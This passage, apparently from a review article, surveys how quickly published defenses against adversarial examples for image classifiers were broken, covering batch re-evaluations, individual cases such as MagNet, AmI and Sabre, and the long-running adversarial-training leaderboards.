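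Athalye and Carlini reply that security against an oblivious attacker has no practical use. Carlini and Wagner had defined such an attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. This is a good argument against the threat model, and most readers of a paper that advertises white-box results would expect the defense to withstand an informed attacker. A case list should include the denoiser but note the disagreement about its claim.

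The denoiser was also broken earlier than the April study alone would suggest. Uesato and colleagues reported the break in a February 2018 preprint, and Athalye and Carlini acknowledge their result. The defense therefore lasted about two months rather than four.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from about two years of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers. They considered only papers that had been accepted at one of those conferences and clearly illustrated some concept. If two defenses shared an idea, or seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break.

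Even so, thirteen out of thirteen can't be treated as a failure rate the way seven out of nine can, because the thirteen were picked from a larger pool. Carlini estimates that each recent conference had received 50 to 100 submissions on defenses, and he describes the thirteen only as ones that looked interesting. They are also not fully independent, since Pang is the first author of three.

The table lists the defenses from oldest to newest. The first public version is the earliest known preprint, except for EMPIR (the conference submission) and error-correcting codes (the conference publication). The break date for all of them is 19 February 2020.

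| Defense | Venue | First public version | Age at the break, in months | Broken before its conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers | ICML 2019 | February 2018 | 24 | No |
| Temporal dependency | ICLR 2019 | September 2018 | 17 | No |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | NeurIPS 2018 | December 2018 | 14 | No |
| Ensemble diversity | ICML 2019 | January 2019 | 13 | No |
| The Odds Are Odd | ICML 2019 | February 2019 | 12 | No |
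| k-Winners-Take-All | ICLR 2020 | May 2019 | 9 | **Yes** |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | ICLR 2020 | May 2019 | 9 | **Yes** |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | ICLR 2020 | May 2019 | 9 | **Yes** |
| ME-Net | ICML 2019 | May 2019 | 9 | No |
| EMPIR | ICLR 2020 | September 2019 | 5 | **Yes** |
| Mixup inference | ICLR 2020 | September 2019 | 5 | **Yes** |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | NeurIPS 2019 | October 2019 | 4 | No |
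| Error-correcting codes | NeurIPS 2019 | December 2019 | 2 | No |

Five of the thirteen defenses were broken before their conference, ICLR 2020, which opened 67 days after the preprint reporting the breaks. The median age of the thirteen defenses when they were broken was nine months. One of them, temporal dependency, protects speech recognition, not image classification.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, so they stopped once they had a clearly stronger attack, even if it did not reduce a defense's accuracy to 0%. They still report that most of the defenses add no robustness, even partial, and that their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Several papers had combined their method with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a model trained against a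 weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one.

k-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues, shows what reviewers were still accepting two years after the ICLR 2018 study. In an ordinary network each layer computes a list of numbers y and passes on all the positive ones. Xiao and colleagues pass on only the k largest:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

A tiny change to the image can alter which entries are among the k largest. The network's output then jumps, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the output a short distance away. The designers intended to mask the gradient this way, but an attacker can estimate the direction of change by another method.

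Most of the other authors had tried to avoid this mistake. By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in the 2017 batch. He adds that the defenses failed in essentially the same way as in 2018, although their authors had argued at length that their results were not caused by attacks getting stuck.

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the defenses' authors and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply to the first message. These break dates are more reliable than most because nobody is known to have contested the results.

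### Nine defenses that adapt to each input

Adaptive test-time defenses, a newer family, do extra computation for every image they classify. Some adjust the image to remove harmful changes, while others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-measured the robustness of nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Seven had appeared at conferences or workshops and two only as preprints. The oldest, by Shi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, had been public as ICLR submissions since October 2020. The newest, by Kang and colleagues, had been public since October 2021. The nine defenses were therefore between four and sixteen months old at the break date.

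The table gives robust accuracy and names each defense by the first author of its paper. Each defense is built around a classifier, and adversarial training has already made some of these classifiers robust. The comparison in the last column matters most.

| Defense | Claimed | Re-measured | Share of the claim lost | Classifier without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 93% | 0.0% |
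| Chen | 34.5% | 5.6% | 84% | 0.0% |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 81% | 7.7% |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 52% | 0.0% |
| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 17% | 49.3% |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 16% | 66.6% |
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 10% | 53.9% |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 9% | 59.4% |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 7% | 63.0% |

Two of the rows come from tests with different settings from the rest. Chen's figures are for changes of at most two brightness steps per pixel instead of eight, and Croce and colleagues tested Mao's defense on batches of 50 images instead of the 512 used in the original paper.

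None of the bottom five defenses does better than the classifier it is supposed to protect, and four do worse, although each lost a fairly small share of its claimed robustness. As with thermometer encoding, the break is complete when measured by what the new method adds. Yoon's defense is the clearest partial break of the nine, because it raises a classifier's robustness from zero to 33.7%, about half the claimed figure.

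Kang and colleagues' evaluation of their defense looked careful but was misleading. They attacked a robust classifier with AutoAttack, then tested their defended version on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no successful change, and because the classifier was robust, most of the "adversarial" images were unaltered photographs. When Croce and colleagues ran this test themselves, the defended model's accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone. When they instead altered every image as strongly as the limit allowed, the defended model's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

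Without a dedicated study, these defenses might have gone unexamined for longer. RobustBench excludes models that run an optimization while classifying, because its standard attacks are unreliable against them. The defenses are also slow to attack, because nearly every step of an attack requires running the defense. Most of the nine took at least eight times as long as the plain classifier to process an image, and Shi's took 518 times as long.

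### One break date for every defense in a batch

In a batch re-evaluation, the same people decide how hard to attack each defense and what counts as success, so a difference in outcome is more likely to reflect a difference between the defenses. The 2018 study is convincing about adversarial training partly because the researchers who could not break that defense had completely broken six others.

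The times to break from a batch are much less informative. If B is the date of the study and pᵢ is the publication date of defense i, the apparent time to break is

tᵢ = B − pᵢ

and the difference between two defenses in the same batch is

tᵢ − tⱼ = pⱼ − pᵢ

Defenses broken in the same paper share a break date, so their lifetimes differ only because they were published at different times. In the 2020 batch, generative classifiers appear to have lasted 24 months and error-correcting codes two, but only because the generative classifiers were published 22 months earlier. If Tramèr and colleagues had done the same work a year later, every figure in their table would be twelve months larger.

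The range of ages also depends on how far back the attackers looked. Carlini and Wagner took detection methods from the previous year, the oldest of which was nine months old. Tramèr and colleagues went back about two years, and the oldest defense they broke was 24 months old. The difference is therefore not evidence that defenses became more durable between 2017 and 2020.

Statisticians call such observations interval-censored, meaning that the event happened between two dates but nobody saw exactly when. Here the event is when a competent attacker could first have broken the defense, which for many of these defenses was probably the day of publication. A defense with an age of 24 months may have been breakable for almost all of that time. The age is an upper limit on how long the defense held, and an earlier attack by someone else can lower that limit, as happened with the denoiser.

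This problem affects the ICLR 2018 defenses least. They became public at nearly the same time, so none had a head start, and the study that broke them followed soon after. The 97 days are therefore a close upper limit on how long the seven broken defenses lasted, all of which had passed peer review at a leading conference.

Most of this evidence comes from attacks by the same few people. Carlini is an author of the first four studies, and Athalye and Wagner each took part in two of them. Croce and colleagues, a separate group, reached similar conclusions about a different kind of defense. But nobody knows how long the 34 defenses in the first four studies would have lasted if Carlini had not worked on them.

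## Individual defenses broken within days or months

A paper that attacks a single defense provides a separate break date for it and usually explains why the original tests missed the weakness. The six defenses described here appeared between 2017 and 2024. Five were meant to protect models against adversarial examples, and the sixth, InstaHide, was meant to protect training data. Carlini helped attack all of them except adversarial logit pairing.

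### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) built MagNet on the idea that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and that adversarial examples usually lie outside it. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reproduce it, on ordinary images only. MagNet's detectors reject any image that lies too far from what the autoencoders have learned. Its reformer replaces each remaining image with an autoencoder's copy, which should be closer to a natural image, and passes the copy to the classifier.

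MagNet did well against attackers who did not know its parameters. On MNIST, the protected classifier correctly labeled more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of the ten attacks that Meng and Chen tried. They conceded that MagNet failed against a white-box attacker. When they aimed Carlini's attack at the reformer, every resulting image fooled it.

Meng and Chen therefore proposed a grey-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the design but cannot predict which of several autoencoders the defender will use. Picking the autoencoder at random for each run raised accuracy from 0% to 80%. They compared this to cryptography, where a good cipher is secure because there are too many keys to try.

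Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet within the grey-box model in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They built adversarial images against their own copy of the defense, and 99% to 100% of the attacks also worked on the defender's version, with only slightly larger changes to the images. The comparison with keys fails because autoencoders that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, whereas knowing one key does not help an attacker guess another.

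The MagNet preprint appeared in May 2017 and the attack in November, about six months later. The *CCS 2017 Program* (2017) lists the MagNet talk for 31 October, so the break came within 30 days after the talk.

This attack did not refute MagNet's claim about attackers who do not know the defense exists. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (May 2018), Lu, Chen and colleagues still ranked MagNet among the strongest defenses in that setting, but they reported limits there too, using attacks that measure a change by the sum of all pixel differences.

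### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, a month after the study of the ICLR defenses, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to extend adversarial training to ImageNet. They chose adversarial training partly because Athalye and colleagues had been unable to break it. Their new method adds a penalty to the usual training loss J:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( z(xᵢ), z(x̃ᵢ) )

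Here xᵢ is one of m training images, x̃ᵢ is its adversarial version, and z is the network's raw scores, or logits, for an image. D measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and λ is the penalty's weight. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to give both images the same label, and the penalty also trains it to give them similar logits.

Adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels and tried to force a particular wrong label. Adversarial training alone kept 3.9% accuracy, and an undefended network kept 0.7%. However, none of the attacks in the test ran for more than 10 steps.

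Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer. They first raised the number of steps in Kannan and colleagues' released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of images the label the attacker had chosen. An undefended network did about as badly under the same conditions.

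Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images and found that the surface was sometimes bumpier for the defended network. A gradient search generally needed more steps to find a change that fooled the network, but it still found one. In October 2018, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* reached the same conclusion about logit pairing methods in general.

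Kannan and colleagues had a good reason to use short attacks during training, because each additional step slows training and their run used more than 50 graphics cards for about six days. That reason does not apply to the final test, because attacking a finished network with 1,000 steps is slow but takes far less computation than training one.

The original authors privately acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The paper does describe an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, so the break is certain only for the released model. The break came about four months after the preprint.

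### The AmI detector

AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), published at NeurIPS 2018, is a detector of adversarial images for face-recognition models. It relies on the idea that a correct identification should depend on features people can name, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI first finds the neurons, called witnesses, that respond to these features, then makes a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons. If the two versions identify the face as different people, AmI rejects the image as adversarial.

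Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI is not robust. For each image, he chose a wrong identity at random and built an adversarial image that the original network assigned to that identity with high confidence. He repeated this with other identities until the second network happened to agree. The method worked for every image, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, although it wrongly rejected 9.9% of ordinary ones.

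Carlini calls this attack oblivious to the defense, which is true only of how he made each image. Most single attempts failed, and he had to run the images through the defended model to know when to stop. An attacker who did not know about AmI would have done much worse. AmI fails completely against a white-box attacker, and Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks to need far less work.

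AmI's designers had not stated a threat model, so Carlini had no exact claim to test. They told him privately that they had meant to limit the change to each pixel to 0.01, about a third of the limit in most earlier work, and his attack stayed within 0.01. Despite the missing threat model, NeurIPS had selected the paper as a spotlight, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes the result, reporting that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and still works against Carlini's attack with different ones. It also objects that his evaluation considered only missed detections. Neither point shows that the original claim was correct. New settings make a new version of the defense, and testing that version only against the old attack repeats the mistake in Carlini's example of changing a cipher to shift letters by 14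 places instead of 13.

AmI was presented in December 2018 and Carlini's paper appeared in February 2019, so the defense lasted about two months, or longer if an earlier version was public.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora presented at ICML 2020, alters training images before an ordinary learning program uses them, so that the altered images should reveal little about the originals. It makes no claim about adversarial examples, so robust accuracy does not apply to it. It is a defense only in the broad sense that it is meant to protect a model's training data from an attacker.

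In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved impossibility results for instance-encoding schemes under the stronger of two privacy standards. These results go further than an attack because they also apply to future repaired versions. Under the weaker standard, they demonstrated practical attacks on InstaHide. The paper appeared in November 2020, about four months after InstaHide was presented at a conference in July.

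### Sabre's impossible claim

Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, filters each input to remove noise and then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. The May 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini's paper on breaking Sabre, Diallo and Patras claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

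One of their results on MNIST could not be correct for any defense. The paper showed high accuracy against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Let g be a plain grey image in which every pixel has the value 0.5. No pixel of any photograph or drawing is more than 0.5 away from this value, so the attacker may turn every test image into g. Robust accuracy takes the worst allowed change for each image, and therefore

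robust accuracy ≤ average over test inputs (x, y) of 1{f(g) = y}

The attacker submits the same grey image g every time, so a classifier that always labels g "3" is right only when the original image showed a 3. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% of the time. A randomized defense cannot do better, because if it answers k with probability pₖ, its expected accuracy is (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₉)/10, which is also 10%. The digits in MNIST are only roughly balanced, so the maximum accuracy there is slightly higher.

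Carlini gives the claimed accuracy as about 92.66% in his paper and as over 60% in his blog post. The higher figure is an estimate by the language model GPT-4. Carlini showed it an image from the Sabre paper and a checklist for evaluations, and he says he confirmed its answer was correct. Both figures are far above the ceiling.

Sabre's results on a set of spoken commands were almost as suspicious. Its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step PGD attack. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so correctly measured worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack.

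### Four versions of Sabre and four breaks

The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Diallo and Patras wrapped their filter in BPDA, a technique that replaces a missing gradient with an approximation. But the filter already had a usable gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. On MNIST, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3, accuracy then fell below 5% with the original 7 attack steps and to 0% with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 it also fell to 0%.

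Diallo and Patras acknowledged this break and then changed the defense, which led to further attacks.

| Version of the code | Change to the defense | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Removed the BPDA wrapper | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounded pixel values | Added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
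| Third | Rounded inputs to eight levels inside the network | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of each attack step | 4% accuracy |

The rounding in the second version was meant to have a usable gradient, but another bug made its gradient point away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. On MNIST, the attack on this version failed on most images, but it succeeded more often than an attack on an older defense that only rounds every pixel to black or white, which had succeeded on 13% of images. The rest of Sabre therefore made that older defense weaker. Carlini got his CIFAR-10 result on a model he had trained himself with the published code, because the authors had not supplied theirs.

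The third version changed about 300 lines of code, but only one mattered for the attack. That line rounded values without a smooth approximation, so the gradient was zero and PGD could make no progress. The fourth version removed the rounding. Diallo and Patras said this version matched their original experiments, although they had earlier told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part they had accidentally left out. When Carlini ran their standard attack on it, accuracy rose to 100%, whereas their paper reported 93%. He offered no firm explanation for why reversing the attack worked, and Diallo and Patras did not agree to check his adversarial images.

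Carlini sent the defense's developers his second attack about six weeks before he published anything. They replied that the defense needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10, but he received no code or description of it despite six emails and an appeal to the program chairs. He posted the first two breaks on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. The developers released the third version on 24 and 27 May, and he broke it on 27 May, about a week after the conference opened. They released the fourth version on 4 June, and Carlini added its break to a later revision of his paper.

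Private disclosure can lengthen the public time to break. Carlini had a working attack on the second version by late March, but it was not public until May.

### The reply from Sabre's authors

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras his criticism of their evaluation before publishing it, and printed their reply in full. They objected to his use of GPT-4, saying that language models make factual errors and should not judge research papers. Their objection to the method is reasonable, but the argument about the grey image does not depend on a language model.

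On the impossible accuracy, they accepted the theory but replied that no particular attack was guaranteed to find the harmful changes. That reply could support a claim about one attack but not a claim about robustness, because the grey image is a harmful change that anyone can write down without searching. They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, and so also removes noise that was there before the attack. Carlini answered that, if so, doing nothing would be a stronger attack than the ones in their test.

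The two sides also understood "adaptive attack" differently. Diallo and Patras took it to mean choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each input, and they left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They also considered attacks without gradients outside their threat model. Carlini replied that a white-box threat model includes such attacks, because an attacker who can compute gradients is free to ignore them. His criticism of how they defined "adaptive attack" matters more, because readers would have understood the paper's claim about adaptive attacks in the usual sense.

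They also answered Carlini's complaint that attacks on ordinary adversarial training succeeded more than 70% of the time in their MNIST test, when the correct figure was about 11%. They said they had trained their comparison model against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This explains the higher figure, but it also means they compared Sabre with an unusually weak model.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

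Fort and Lakshminarayanan released their multi-resolution defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on 8 August 2024. One argument in its favor was that when an attacker tried to make the network classify an image as a certain object, the added noise began to look like that object in a way a person could recognize. They thanked Carlini for helpful discussions, and he was later one of the four researchers who attacked the defense.

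The attack paper, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, appeared on 22 November, after 106 days. The bug in its first version was a simple one. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8 brightness steps of its starting image. But each round started from the result of the previous one instead of from the original photograph, so the changes added up to as much as

8 + 8 + … + 8 = 8n brightness steps after n rounds

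In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured perturbations of about 15.8 steps after two rounds of the attack and 30.5 after four. After all 20 rounds, perturbations could reach 20 times the limit. The attackers acknowledged the bug in their code on 10 and 12 December 2024. Their corrected attack, which used standard techniques, still removed most of the defense's claimed accuracy.

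The first attack violated the threat model, so a strict reader could date the break to the corrected version. That version came no earlier than December, when the bug was discovered, so the defense would have lasted at least four months.

Fort disagreed about how much protection was left. He reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defense than the public demonstration the attackers had tested. As with adversarial logit pairing, the two sides were measuring different models. An accuracy of 20% would still be less than half of the 48% that the attackers challenged in one of their tests.

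He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered photographs and a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly agreed with the model's labels, which were "road" for an altered photograph of a house and "mountain" for one of the sea. If a change alters what people see, the model's answer is arguably right. But two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence, and this argument cannot restore the original claim, which used the original labels and the usual limit of 8 brightness steps.

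### Faulty evaluations and new attacks

Badly tested defenses might fall faster than those that take a new idea to break. Adversarial logit pairing, AmI and Sabre all failed because of faulty tests. Kannan and colleagues stopped the attack too early, AmI's designers stated no threat model and missed a simple attack on a single network, and Sabre's test code contained a bug. Attackers had to adapt known techniques to break MagNet and "Ensemble everything everywhere". Of the six defenses, only InstaHide clearly needed a new type of attack, so the seven ICLR 2018 defenses are useful additional cases, because Athalye and colleagues had to devise new techniques to break them.

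| What the break required | Cases and approximate time to break |
|---|---|
| Correcting a faulty test | Sabre, at least 6 weeks; AmI, at least 2 months; adversarial logit pairing, 4 months |
| Adapting known techniques | "Ensemble everything everywhere", 3.5 months; MagNet, 6 months |
| Devising new attacks | ICLR 2018 defenses, 3 months; InstaHide, at least 4 months |

Defenses broken by standard attacks and those that required new techniques lasted for overlapping lengths of time, and several of the times are only minimums. Adversarial logit pairing, which was broken by a longer run of a standard attack, outlasted the seven defenses that required new techniques. There are too few cases to confirm or rule out a difference between the two groups.

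Calendar time is also a poor test of the idea, because most of it may pass before anyone tries an attack. The third version of Sabre is the only case here without a long wait, because Carlini was already expecting the code. He broke the defense on the day its code was fully released, which suggests that an expert can expose a faulty evaluation within hours of looking at it. No similar measurement exists for a defense that needed a new attack, so we cannot compare how much working time the two kinds of break take.

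### What single cases can show

Individual cases are good evidence of why defenses fail. Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and saw the accuracy fall, and Carlini traced Sabre's figures to one line of code. Published dates need checking, even when they come from the attackers. Carlini writes in his paper on Sabre that ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, appeared in December 2019 and was broken two months later. The ME-Net preprint had been public since May 2019, so the defense actually lasted nine months.

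These cases cannot show how long a defense typically lasts, because they are not a random sample. Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses in a year, 10 are broken within six months, and the other 90 remain unbroken for at least three years. A list of breaks compiled after one year would contain only the 10, with an average lifetime of under six months. The list would be the same whether the other 90 were excellent or nobody had examined them.

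Attackers also prefer prominent targets. AmI had been a spotlight paper, and Sabre was due at a leading security conference. In his post about Sabre, Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense at one of four top security conferences before he did. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defenses. An offer like this would shorten the life of weak defenses only at those four conferences.

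A conference's timing can also affect when a break is published. Carlini published the Sabre breaks when he did partly because the talk was approaching. He also broke the honeypot defense in September 2020, before its talk at CCS, but he broke AI-Guardian in July 2023, after its conference in May.

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible publication date where an earlier public version may exist. On the first date listed for Sabre, Carlini already had working attacks on the released code. The table omits the fourth version of Sabre because its break has no exact date.

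| Defense | Publication date | Break date | Time to break | Break relative to the conference talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | May 2017 | November 2017 | About 6 months | 1 to 30 days after |
| Adversarial logit pairing | March 2018 | July 2018 | About 4 months | No talk known |
| AmI | By December 2018 | February 2019 | At least about 2 months | About 2 months after |
| InstaHide | By July 2020 | November 2020 | At least about 4 months | About 4 months after |
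| Sabre, first two versions | By late March 2024 | 6 May 2024 | At least about 6 weeks | About 14 days before |
| Sabre, third version | 24 to 27 May 2024 | 27 May 2024 | 0 to 3 days | About 7 days after |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 8 August 2024 | 22 November 2024 | 106 days | No talk known |

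## Defenses that lasted years

A defense can stay unbroken for years because attackers keep failing or because nobody competent tries. Adversarial training has remained unbroken since 2017, although many people have attacked it and published their results. Two lesser-known defenses, Barrage of Random Transforms and AAA, lasted about three years and almost four years respectively, but there is little sign that anyone had tried a suitable attack on them before then. Many more defenses have no known break and no record of a serious attempt to break them.

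### How adversarial training works

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the best-known form of adversarial training in June 2017. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimum over θ of average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed x′ of L(x′, y; θ) ]

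The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image to find an allowed change that raises the current network's loss as far as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their true labels.
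4. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, using ten attack steps per batch. Each step could change a pixel by up to 2/255, within a total limit of 8/255. Every batch therefore needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

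The method needs a working gradient to train, so it has no built-in tendency to obfuscate gradients. But if PGD misses some kind of harmful change during training, the network isn't trained to resist it, and a better attack could find it later. Because the method comes without a proof of robustness, researchers can only learn whether such an attack exists by continuing to search for one.

### Four years of attacks on one MNIST network

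In June 2017, Madry and colleagues publicly challenged anyone to fool an adversarially trained network that reads MNIST digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At first they kept the weights secret and published only a digital fingerprint of the model file, so that anyone could check later that they had not swapped the network. The best black-box attack in this phase reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. They released the weights on 19 October 2017 and opened a white-box leaderboard on 6 November.

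Attackers submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers ran a program that checked that the changes stayed within the pixel limit and measured the model's accuracy. The first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that let changes exceed the limit, and a similar bug would have made a submission invalid here.

The table gives the best starting attack and every later white-box entry. Each hundredth of a percentage point is one image.

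| Date | Attack | Accuracy left | Additional images fooled since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | 100-step PGD with 50 restarts | 89.62% | 0 |
| 23 May 2018 | First-order attack on the score difference | 88.85% | 77 |
| 13 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 83 |
| 6 January 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.59% | 103 |
| 13 January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, merged settings | 88.56% | 106 |
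| 28 February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% | 120 |
| 28 August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 126 |
| 16 October 2019 | First-order attack with quantized gradients | 88.32% | 130 |
| 14 January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% | 137 |
| 15 February 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% | 149 |
| "29 February 2019" | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% | 156 |
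| 28 October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% | 158 |
| 30 August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | 162 |

There was no 29 February in 2019. The year was probably 2020, a leap year, because 88.06% then fits between the entries before and after it. Tashiro and colleagues also reported that their 88.13% ranked first when they submitted it in February 2020, which could not be true if somebody had reached 88.06% a year earlier.

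Over almost four years, nine submitters lowered the accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, or less than 2% of the starting figure. This is erosion, far short of even a partial break. The gains also shrank over time, with the first outside entry accounting for nearly half of the total drop and the last 18 months adding only 13 misclassified images. Madry and colleagues stopped accepting submissions on 3 May 2022.

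The starting figure of 89.62% accuracy already came from a thorough attack, which ran 100-step PGD from 50 different random starting points. A single run left 92.52%. The restarts lowered accuracy more than all the later entries combined. If the organizers had reported the single run, the same network would seem to have lost 4.5 points since 2017.

Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, ranked above every gradient-based attack on the leaderboard for a month in early 2020. This is one of the signs of obfuscated gradients. However, the leaderboard was missing a carefully tuned PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues from 2019, which Tashiro and colleagues cite as having already reached 88.21%. The gradients on this network did work, although they were harder to use than they should have been.

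The MNIST network's four-year survival also applies only to attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Tashiro and colleagues note that Madry and colleagues had warned of gradient masking in their own network when attacks instead limit the Euclidean size of the change.

### CIFAR-10 and the cost of small gains

Madry and colleagues ran a second challenge on CIFAR-10, in which attackers could change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. They released the challenge network's weights on 10 December 2017.

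| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2017 | 20-step PGD | 47.04% |
| 21 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 24 August 2018 | 20-step PGD with 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| By March 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 43.99% |

The last two figures come from Tashiro and colleagues, and the leaderboard may have had later entries. The network lost 3.05 points, about 6% of the starting figure, in a little over two years. More than half of that loss came from restarting the original attack ten times.

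These attacks also ranked in the order expected when a network's gradients are not obfuscated. In February 2019, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* introduced an attack that only queries the network and reported that it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47.16%. The best white-box attack at the time reduced it to 44.71%.

Tashiro and colleagues' attack shows how much computation it took to fool the network on the last few images. Restarting PGD from random points often fails because an adversarially trained network gives almost the same output at all of them, so every run gets stuck in the same place. Their attack first picks a random weighting of the network's output scores, moves the image in the direction that most increases the weighted sum, and starts PGD from there. With 440 steps per image, this left 44.32% accuracy. Using 3,200 steps lowered accuracy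 by another 0.33 points, which beat the previous record, set with 180,000 steps per image, by four images out of 10,000.

The same attack did much more damage to feature scattering, a 2019 defense that generates its training examples differently. Ordinary PGD with 20 restarts left that defense with 56.49% accuracy, and the new starting points reduced this to 39.52%. In the same comparison, Madry and colleagues' network from the CIFAR-10 challenge lost less than two points, so the attack found only a small overestimate there, although it was clearly strong enough to expose a larger one.

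A defense can last without being strong, though. Madry and colleagues' claim has survived partly because it was modest. Their CIFAR-10 network classifies about 44% of photographs correctly under attack, so an attacker who stays within the limit can still fool it on more than half.

### What RobustBench adds

The two challenges each tracked one network, while RobustBench applies the same test to many. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to eight brightness steps had 98 defended networks. Madry and colleagues' entry had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the figure that years of separate attacks had reached. The top entry, a 2024 network that also relies on adversarial training and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 73.71%. The best known robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2017, mostly through larger networks and more data, while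 the figure for Madry and colleagues' network has barely changed.

The list also records what happens to components that researchers add to such networks. The table gives three cases in which an attack that accounted for the new component reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Adapted attack | Same network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
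| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

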